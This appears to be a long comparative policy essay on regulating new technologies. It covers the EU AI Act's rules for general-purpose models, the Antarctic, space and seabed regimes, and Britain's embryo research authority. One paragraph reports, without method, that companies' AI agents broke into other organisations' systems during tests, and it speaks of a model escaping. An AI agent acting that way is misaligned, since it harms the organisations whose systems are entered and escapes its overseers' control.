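The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, banning a few practices and setting requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. This approach did not suit a model that could write poems, screen job applicants and draft computer code.

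Specialists noticed the gap early. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* that it and others warned of it in August 2021. The group has an interest in saying so, but the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) dates the first calls to the same month. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, soon added an article under which general-purpose AI fell outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. France, the next chair, proposed duties for general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ways. Member states discussed the French text in May 2022, according to Agence Europe.

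The Council was a week from finishing its draft when ChatGPT came out. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised legislators. They could be surprised despite the earlier warnings, because a few experts can know about a gap for a year before most politicians care. Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to leave the underlying models to codes of conduct, but the deal of 9 December 2023 set binding rules specifically for those models.

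ChatGPT therefore changed the Act's contents more than its timing, much as the Elixir deaths did with the 1938 drug law. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, thinks it made the contents worse. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes his complaint that the chatbot created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". His objection resembles Romano's criticism of financial laws. The fifteen months of discussion before ChatGPT's release weaken his objection, but the extra duties for the most capable models did emerge late in the negotiations.

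Since August 2025, the Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, such as a two-day deadline for reporting an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

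The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order a provider to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, none of which hosts a frontier developer, only the EU legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated.

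By early December 2026, the AI Office had apparently not fined any model provider. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

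Some news reports call this an investigation, but according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that requests for information always come first and that an investigation was possible. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although the companies had been reporting incidents.

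The break-ins exposed an uncertainty in the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies may contest that reading in court. Even if it holds, the office would gain authority over a dangerous test only after the test had gone wrong. China's exemption for unreleased models leaves a similar gap. People first encountered this technology as a finished product, and both sets of rules focus on the release of products.

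In an open letter described in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners urge the EU AI Office to move from asking questions to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The office may have too few staff to do so quickly. It has more than 140, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

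### Speed, preparation and powers

| Shock | What followed | Time after the shock | What existed beforehand | Powers over industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | ARPA | 4 months | Military space projects | None |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | NASA opened | 12 months | An agency with 8,000 staff | None |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol signed | 28 months | A UN forum, a convention and a target date | Binding cuts, enforced by each country |
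| ChatGPT, November 2022 | China's interim measures | 8 months | A regulator and a register of algorithms | Assessment before public release |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | British institute | 11 months | A taskforce set up that spring | None, tests by agreement |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | American institute announced | 11 months | A federal standards laboratory | None, tests by agreement |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU rules for general-purpose models agreed | 12 months | A bill from 2021 | Orders and fines, from August 2026 |

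Governments could create ARPA and the AI institutes quickly, in part because no company had to give anything up. Binding limits usually took longer. The Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989, and the EU gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026, in each case a little over three and a half years after the shock. China was the exception, but its speed depended on a regulator that could issue binding rules without a parliamentary vote.

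Preparation affected how much power new institutions received as well as how quickly they were created. The EU was already considering a bill to which legislators could add duties for model developers, whereas Britain and the United States had no comparable bill close to passing in 2023. Responses also depended on what people feared. Sputnik was a rival's achievement, so Americans wanted to catch up. The ozone hole could harm every country, and none wanted to outdo the others in producing CFCs. Governments saw ChatGPT as both a danger and an opportunity, and they have wavered between controlling AI and competing to build it. Britain's taskforce shifted its focus from building AI towards safety within months, while the American center has been renamed in ways that shift the emphasis away from safety.

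An institution's legal basis also affects how well it survives once the alarm fades. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, the core of the original 2021 proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that the EU left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. Changing that date would have needed another vote by member states and Parliament. The American reporting duty rested on an executive order, and one signature ended it. An institution can also last without a statute. ARPA began with a departmental directive and has lasted almost seventy years, probably because the armed forces wanted what it paid for. A body that tests companies' products for danger has no such customer.

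## Treaties made early for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed

Governments agreed on rules for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed with much less evidence of harm than they had for the Montreal Protocol, which they signed after scientists had measured damage to the ozone layer. The Option Space notes that governments negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any major disaster, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. Only the seabed regime includes a regulator with binding powers.

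### The Antarctic Treaty

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British party that was trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but rejected everyone else's and reserved the right to make their own. Both built research stations for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific programme, and each worried that the other might use its stations for military purposes.

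Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim to territory, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Argentina could still claim part of the continent, and the Soviet Union could still reject that claim. But building a new base no longer helped a country win territory, so countries had less reason to race for the best sites.

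The treaty also forbids military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Armed forces may still carry supplies and support research. Any country with a vote under the treaty can send observers to any station at any time, and they can inspect ships and aircraft that are unloading. There is no international inspectorate, and the observers cannot order anyone to stop a violation. Agreeing to inspections was still an unusual concession from the Soviet Union, which was resisting them on its own territory. It probably had little to hide in Antarctica and wanted to see what the Americans were doing there.

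In 1982 Argentina and Britain fought a war over the Falkland Islands. Neither took the fighting into the Antarctic Treaty area, which begins at 60 degrees south, although British forces retook one island about 60 kilometres north of that line. The treaty may have helped keep the war out of the area, but neither country had much to gain from fighting farther south.

### The minerals convention and the mining ban

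The Antarctic Treaty did not mention mining. Any mining rule would have had to specify who could license a mine, which would have raised the question of ownership that Article IV had set aside. After oil prices rose sharply in 1973, governments began to think about Antarctic oil, although nobody had found a deposit worth extracting. They started formal negotiations in 1982 and completed the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in June 1988.

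The convention would have created a regulator for mining in Antarctica. A commission would have had to agree by consensus before any area could be opened to mining. A smaller committee for each area would then have approved individual projects and could have suspended them. Many of the negotiating countries signed the convention.

In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the Bahía Paraíso, ran aground near an American research station in Antarctica and leaked about 600,000 litres of diesel fuel. The Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska followed two months later. Both accidents showed what oil does in cold water far from help, though neither ship was involved in Antarctic mining. In May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the mining convention, and France soon joined him in calling for a ban on mining. The convention could not take effect without the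 countries that claimed Antarctic territory, so their refusals were enough to stop it.

The two spills were only part of the reason the convention failed. Environmental groups had campaigned against Antarctic mining for years, and Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, disliked the convention because it offered Australia no royalties from land it claimed. The spills were still unusual in helping to defeat a drafted agreement, since disasters elsewhere had helped to pass drafted laws or made them stricter. They had this effect because a more cautious option, a mining ban, was available and no company was making money from mining in Antarctica.

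Governments signed the Madrid Protocol in October 1991, and it took effect in January 1998. It bans all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The United States had wanted to keep mining possible and agreed only after negotiators added a way to withdraw.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From January 2048, any country with a vote can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would then require a majority at the conference that includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991. All 26 would later have to ratify the change, and a binding system for regulating mines would have to be in force. If the conference approved a change that did not take effect within three years, any country could leave after giving two years' notice, so it could not start mining this way before about 2053.

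Nobody has yet found a way to mine profitably in Antarctica, so the ban has had no serious test. In 2024 British members of parliament heard evidence that a Russian ship had surveyed the Weddell Sea for oil. Russia maintained that the work was scientific research, which the ban exempts. This claim is hard to disprove because a survey for research would be much the same as a survey for oil.

### The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement

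Within five years of Sputnik's launch, both superpowers had exploded nuclear weapons in space. An American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962 damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. The superpowers banned such tests the next year. In June 1966 each submitted a draft of a broader treaty on the use of space, and governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967.

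Under the Outer Space Treaty, no country may claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory. Countries may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and they may not build military bases or test weapons on the Moon. The treaty does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. Countries may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving reasonable notice, but they have no right to inspect a satellite or a rocket before launch.

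The Outer Space Treaty has no regulator partly because governments carried out almost all spaceflight at the time, and much of it was secret. An international licensing body would have had to examine the superpowers' spy satellites. The two governments also disagreed about who could operate in space, with the Soviet Union wanting only states and the United States wanting to allow companies as well. As a compromise, the treaty lets companies operate if their own government authorises and continually supervises them, and that government is responsible for what they do. The United States meets this duty through the FAA's launch licences.

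Each country therefore regulates its own companies, with no authority above the countries themselves. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test that left more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. Countries are supposed to consult each other before doing anything that could interfere with another country's spacecraft, but nobody could compel China to do so.

Neither superpower is known to have put a nuclear weapon into orbit, but in the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed a missile designed to enter a low orbit and drop its warhead before completing a circuit. American officials decided that the test flights did not breach the treaty because there was no sign that they had carried nuclear warheads. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit. Russia denied this, but in April it vetoed a Security Council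 resolution that urged countries to respect the ban.

The treaty also does not make clear whether a company may own what it mines on the Moon. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle this by declaring the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and committing its members to set up an international system to manage mining when it was "about to become feasible". The agreement did not define this trigger or specify who would decide when it had been met. Congress left a similar gap when it barred the FAA from regulating the safety of spaceflight passengers without specifying what the industry had to learn first.

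Fewer than twenty countries have joined the Moon Agreement, and none of them has sent people into space on its own rockets. Opponents in the United States feared that an international authority would control lunar mining and redistribute the profits, as diplomats were then proposing for the seabed. When companies became seriously interested in space mining, the countries that hosted them wrote their own rules. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than fifty countries have since signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding American text under which extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory.

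### A regulator for an industry that had not begun

The deep seabed has polymetallic nodules, metal-rich lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many of them lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to all humanity. The law of the sea negotiations, which covered this among other issues, lasted from 1973 to 1982.

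Mining companies spent heavily on exploration during the 1970s and expected to start mining the seabed soon, so governments argued over the terms as if large sums were at stake. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wanted a site had to survey an area large enough for two. The International Seabed Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. Companies also had to sell their technology to the Enterprise and accept limits on production, which protected countries with mines on land. The United States under President Ronald Reagan, Britain and West Germany refused to sign.

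By the early 1990s metal prices had fallen and mining looked decades away. A 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and gave groups of states with a special interest in mining more power to block decisions. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved membership. In July 2026, members elected Italy to the Authority's governing Council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

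The Authority is fully anticipatory because it has had the power to license or forbid mining since 1994, before anyone had mined commercially. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that it has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. The 17 in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover 1.23 million square kilometres, about three times the area of California.

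The International Seabed Authority cannot easily refuse a mining application that its experts support. A commission of experts reviews each application for the Authority's 36-member Council. If the commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the application only with a two-thirds majority that also includes a majority in each of four voting groups. Three of those groups have only four members each. If two of the four members in the group of large investors vote for a mine, it goes ahead even when the other 34 Council members vote to reject it, because that group has no majority for rejection. Industrial countries obtained this rule in 1994 because they feared that developing countries would outvote them.

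### The two-year rule

The 1994 agreement also protects companies against indefinite delay. A country whose company plans to apply to mine can ask the Council to finish the necessary rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and the company applies, the Council must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council can still reject it.

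The Pacific state of Nauru used the provision in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The company planned to apply in 2023 and start mining in 2024, according to Mongabay's *Deep sea mining rules delayed two more years mining start remains unclear* (2023). The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no rules in place. IISD's *Obstacles remain to developing robust comprehensive deep sea mining rules* reports that the Council responded by deciding how to interpret the provision and setting a new timetable. The Council maintained that commercial mining should not begin without rules, and aimed to finish them in 2025.

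It missed that date too. In July 2025 the Council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations but was still far from agreement, as Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*. A year later delegates were working on a third version of the combined text and had still not settled how to protect the environment, prevent monopolies, or calculate the cost of damage to ecosystems that scientists have barely studied. One observer asked, "How can we quantify what we do not yet know?" The Authority has faced this problem, Collingridge's first difficulty, for three decades.

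Ignorance only partly explains the delay in agreeing on mining rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or pause, and they have little reason to hurry because mining probably won't start without rules. But delay has a disadvantage even for them. The Authority's experts found that many companies were spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and the companies blamed the lack of rules. Exploration supplies much of the knowledge about deep-sea life needed to write good rules, so the delay may be prolonging the ignorance that helps to justify it.

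### American licences for international waters

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. He relied on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress passed as a temporary measure until a treaty was in place. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued four exploration licences under the act in 1984, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin still holds two of them.

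In January 2026 NOAA issued a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for both the next day, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The subsidiary also increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, part of which overlaps with sites the Authority had assigned to the company's other subsidiaries for exploration. By late 2026 at least seven companies had applied to NOAA since the order. Alberts and Alegría calculate that American applications and existing licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has set aside for mining activities there in 25 years.

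Official announcements can make these applications sound further along than they are. An application goes through several stages:

| Stage | The Metals Company's application to explore and mine |
|---|---|
| NOAA finds the information complete | Announced in August 2026 |
| Public comments and a hearing | Hearing planned for 13 October |
| NOAA certifies that the company and its plans qualify | Decision expected by mid-December |
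| NOAA grants a licence and permit | The company expects this by the end of March 2027 |

NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) establishes only the first of these stages. The December decision concerns certification (Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*), although some reports in November described it as a decision on the permit itself. NOAA has already certified a separate, exploration-only application from the company, covering about 122,000 square kilometres (Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA’s USA B Exploration License Application*). Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, complaining that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

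The US government awarded its first seabed mineral leases in November 2026, in American waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre, as Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*.

NOAA argues that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that countries need only show reasonable regard for one another's interests. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, calls any mining outside the Authority a violation of international law. The American position has some precedent, because Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union passed similar laws in the early 1980s, but those countries or their successors later joined the Authority. The United States never joined the convention, so it cannot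 be in breach of it. Its opponents must therefore show that the Authority's exclusive control has become customary law that binds all countries, including one that has objected since 1982.

The Authority has more control over the companies that hold its contracts. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 of them asking about possible breaches of their obligations, including the duty to respect the Authority's control of the seabed. All of them replied that there were none. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the international court for such cases, saying it had never told them what they were suspected of. On 18 July the judges ordered the Authority to give the two subsidiaries that information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) describes this as the first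 contested case under the seabed regime. The judges have not ruled on whether the companies broke their contracts.

Later that month the Council extended the exploration contract of one of the two companies. Several governments stressed that the extension did not clear the company of wrongdoing. Greenpeace argued that the company had used data collected under its contract with the Authority to support its parent company's American application, and that extending the contract without consequences would encourage others. Council members could reasonably reply that a regulator should not punish a company before finishing its inquiry. Members also considered asking the court whether mining outside the regime is legal, but could not agree on the questions.

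### Why governments agreed early

Low stakes are probably the best explanation for early agreement. The strongest evidence comes from the seabed, where the same countries negotiated over the same nodules twice. In the 1970s, when companies expected to mine soon, the talks took nine years and produced a text that the leading industrial states rejected. In 1994, when mining looked remote, most of those states accepted a revised text. The lower stakes do not fully explain the agreement, because the revisions favoured the industrial states, but developing countries also found it easier to make concessions over profits that nobody expected for decades.

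The absence of an industry mattered for similar reasons. When governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, whaling fleets were killing tens of thousands of whales a year in the surrounding seas, and the treaty did not regulate whaling. A separate convention of 1980 covers krill and toothfish fishing, and Russia and China have used its consensus rule to block several proposed marine reserves. Governments were similarly willing to ban military activities they were not carrying out, but they kept the ones they already valued.

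| Treaty | What it forbade | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases, weapons tests and new claims | Whaling and existing claims |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit and claims to territory | Spy satellites and long-range missiles |
| Seabed Arms Control Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor | Submarines armed with nuclear missiles |

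Fear of a rival explains the military bans better than the mining rules. The United States and the Soviet Union each gained from keeping the other's weapons out of Antarctica and orbit, and neither had to give up a weapon it relied on. The main dispute over seabed mining was between rich and poor countries. Each side wanted a larger share of the same proceeds, so a rule that helped one left less for the other. Rivalry can also encourage mining. Trump's 2025 order aimed to reduce American dependence on other countries for minerals, which gives his government a reason to mine before its rivals do.

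The Option Space suggests that an early agreement on AI would be harder to reach because of domestic competition, security concerns and political polarisation. The comparison with the seabed supports the point about competition, since companies were already selling AI products when governments began to discuss controls.

The treaties on Antarctica and space provide little evidence that early rules restrain a state that wants to do what they forbid. Mining in Antarctica has never been profitable, and a nuclear weapon in orbit had few advantages over a missile on the ground. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered orbit only briefly, which suggests that a determined government would look for a way around the ban on orbital nuclear weapons.

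Nauru is the state most likely to have been restrained by one of these regimes. It wanted seabed mining to start, had a willing company and used the strongest procedure available. Yet three years after the deadline, no company had applied to the Authority to mine. The lack of rules probably made investors wary, although The Metals Company also had to raise money and develop its equipment. The regime may have held Nauru back more through delay than through its power to refuse.

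The United States is a harder test because it is powerful and outside the convention. The Authority cannot stop it from issuing permits, but the Authority's members could make those permits less valuable. The convention bars them from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the regime. The Metals Company has depended on Allseas, a firm based in Switzerland, for its mining ship and has tested its nodules at a smelter in Japan. Both countries are members, and if they forbade their companies to take part, an American permit would be much harder to use. But the Authority would be relying on national governments to act, and in July 2026, 49 members were at least two years behind on their dues and six had never paid anything.

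## Regulators for embryo research and gene technology

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. In IVF, an embryologist fertilises an egg in a laboratory and a doctor places the embryo in the womb. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study outside the body, and no country had a law on such research. Britain passed one in 1990 and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed clinics and laboratories since 1991. Unlike the International Seabed Authority, the HFEA has had an active industry to regulate from the start.

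### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

In July 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for IVF and embryo research. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that the committee considered 695 submissions from the public and evidence from around 300 experts and organisations but never explained how they affected its conclusions. In July 1984 the committee proposed a statutory licensing authority and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Three of its sixteen members opposed embryo research altogether.

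The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak appears around then. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that the streak marks when the embryo begins to form the precursor of the brain and spinal cord. Until then, an embryo can still split into twins or merge with another embryo, so it is hard to call it one particular individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. Opponents answered that development is continuous, and that an embryo able to become two people deserves at least as much protection as one that can become only one.

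Warnock's committee accepted that no single moment in an embryo's development was biologically decisive. It wanted a fixed limit in days that Parliament could put into criminal law and inspectors could check against laboratory records. In an interview quoted by BioEdge, Warnock later called this cut-off the only reason the proposals got through Parliament.

The limit also did not hinder scientists at the time. An American government ethics board had proposed 14 days in 1979, when researchers struggled to keep embryos alive and two weeks seemed ample, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* Nobody came close to the limit until 2016. The low stakes made the limit easier to adopt, as they had with the rules on mining in Antarctica.

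### Why scientists wanted a regulator

*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) reports that most of the peers and MPs who debated the Warnock report that autumn opposed embryo research. Soon after the Lords debate, an official at the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds British medical science, warned colleagues that ministers were worried about pressure for a moratorium. The minister responsible for health was expected to ask the profession to regulate itself urgently. An MRC advisory group had already drafted a plan for voluntary licensing, run jointly with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists.

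In December 1984 the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban creating or using an embryo except to help a woman become pregnant. The Commons backed it in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66. Powell depended on the few days set aside for backbenchers' bills, and that June his opponents used up the time with a long debate about a by-election, so the bill never reached a final vote.

The MRC and the Royal College set up their Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985, weeks after the Commons vote. A minister told the Commons that the MRC would pay for it out of its government grant (Hansard (1985)). The Authority issued guidelines and inspected laboratories, but nobody had to obey it. A speaker in the 1990 Commons debate pointed out that scientists could still legally have tried to clone people or create human-animal hybrids (Hansard (1990)).

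A ban remained possible throughout these years. In 1987 the government published two versions of a proposed law, one allowing research under licence and the other effectively banning it. The Scientist's *UK embryo research law is now in embryo* reported that, judging by earlier votes, four in five MPs wanted to give the embryo the rights of a person. Powell's bill had won roughly that share of the vote in 1985, but fewer than half of all MPs had taken part.

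The threat of a ban gave scientists a reason to want regulation. Without a licensing law, they would have been free to work only until Parliament next voted on a ban. Licensing would give them a legal right to work and let uneasy MPs permit research without having to trust the researchers. *The embryo as moral work object* calls the creation of the HFEA crucial to the passage of the Act. Franklin, in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, describes the result as a bargain in which scientists got permission in return for very close supervision, backed by criminal penalties. American drug makers in the 1930s had no such reason to want a strong regulator, because the weak 1906 Act would stay in force if the new bill failed.

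Scientists also had to persuade MPs that the research was useful. Their best example was preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test an embryo for inherited disease before placing it in the womb. Powell approved of PGD, which divided his supporters. The campaigners replied that nobody could develop it without research on embryos. In a 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 per cent when the pollsters mentioned eliminating genetic disease.

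Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this political pressure did much to start serious work on PGD in 1986. The dates fit, but embryologists also learned that year of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that made it practical to test a few cells. Johnson also had a stake in this account, as one of the scientists who began the campaign.

The Commons voted for licensed research in April 1990, by 364 to 193. Five days earlier, a team led by the fertility doctor Robert Winston had announced the first pregnancy after preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), and Winston believed that this had decisively changed MPs' minds. The announcement cannot be the whole explanation, because the Lords had already voted for research in February, by 234 to 80. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990 (Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology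 Act (1990)*).

### The British authority at work

Under the Act, anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo outside the body without a licence commits a crime. Keeping one past 14 days carries up to ten years in prison. The HFEA inspects clinics and laboratories, attaches conditions to their licences, and can suspend or revoke them. Doctors and embryo researchers may not chair the HFEA or make up a majority of its members, so the profession cannot regulate itself as it did after 1985.

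The HFEA has used these powers to refuse people with strong claims to sympathy. In 1996 it refused to let Diane Blood conceive with sperm doctors had taken from her dying husband, because he had not consented in writing. The Court of Appeal agreed that treatment in Britain would be unlawful but made the HFEA reconsider whether she could take the sperm abroad, and she was treated in Belgium. In 2002 the HFEA refused to let a couple select an embryo whose tissue would match their sick son's. The couple went to a clinic in Chicago, and the HFEA relaxed its policy in 2004.

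Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has approved controversial research. In 2016 it let Kathy Niakan, a scientist in London, edit the genes of embryos to study early development, on condition that none was placed in a womb. The 1990 Act that created the authority barred it from licensing clinics to alter an embryo's genes for treatment, so Parliament had already ruled out gene-edited babies when the first were announced in 2018.

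The drafters were less successful with cloning, because they foresaw the danger but not the method. The 1990 Act defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, but the Scottish scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 used an unfertilised egg. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover human embryos made this way. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later ruled that the Act did cover such embryos.

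The HFEA also survived a government plan to abolish it. In 2010 a new government announced that it would divide the authority's work among other regulators, as part of a wider reduction in the number of public bodies. Most respondents to a consultation objected, and ministers dropped the plan in 2013.

The effect of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) on patients is easier to measure than its effect on research. Having twins or triplets is the most serious common health risk of IVF, because they are often born early, and the HFEA limited the number of embryos doctors could place in a woman at one time. The share of IVF births that were multiple fell from more than a quarter in the early 1990s to about 4 per cent in 2022. Part of this fall came from better techniques, which made a single embryo more likely to lead to a birth. Multiple births also fell in the United States,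 which had no comparable regulator.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA, which a child inherits from its mother. Faults in it can cause severe, incurable disease. In pronuclear transfer, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg, and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

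The 1990 Act did not allow mitochondrial donation, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit it by regulation. An expert panel convened by the HFEA assessed the technique several times before the law changed and again afterwards, according to BioNews' *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*. Both houses approved the regulations by large majorities in February 2015. A clinic then needed a licence, and each patient needed separate approval. Wellcome, a foundation that helped campaign for the change, records that a team in Newcastle received the first licence in 2017 and that the HFEA approved the first patients in 2018.

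In July 2025 the team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, none with signs of mitochondrial disease (Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment*). The HFEA had approved 35 patients by then and says 25 had undergone the procedure. Scientific American gives 22, possibly because it counted a different stage of treatment.

These results are encouraging, but the group was small and the oldest child was little more than two. Some of the babies carried low levels of their mothers' faulty mitochondrial DNA, which doctors will have to monitor. Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*, from a group critical of the technique, criticizes how little the public had learned before 2025. A newspaper had reported births in 2023, but not how many. The clinic had to protect patients' privacy,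 but a regulator that depends on public trust could have published more.

The American doctor John Zhang moved faster. In 2016 he announced that his team had used a related technique to produce a healthy boy. They had carried out the transfer in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. He did not need to convince an expert panel first, but one birth without a planned series of patients taught other doctors much less than the Newcastle programme did.

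### A law that has aged

In 2023 the HFEA asked the government to update the 1990 Act. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, argues that the regulator's powers no longer suit the industry. Patients now pay privately for 73 per cent of treatment, and many clinics belong to large commercial groups. The HFEA cannot fine a clinic, and suspending a licence may interrupt the treatment of the patients the HFEA is trying to protect. It also has no authority over online companies that arrange treatment in other firms' clinics, such as Apricity, which closed suddenly in December 2024.

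Scientists can now grow embryos up to the 14-day limit, at which point the law requires them to destroy the embryos. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days so that scientists could study a stage when some pregnancies fail and congenital diseases begin (BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Opponents can fairly object that a limit means little if it is extended as soon as it prevents any research. Supporters can reply that the 1984 committee was weighing benefits against unease, and that the benefits of a later limit were then only theoretical. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, planned to publish a review of the rule in autumn 2026.

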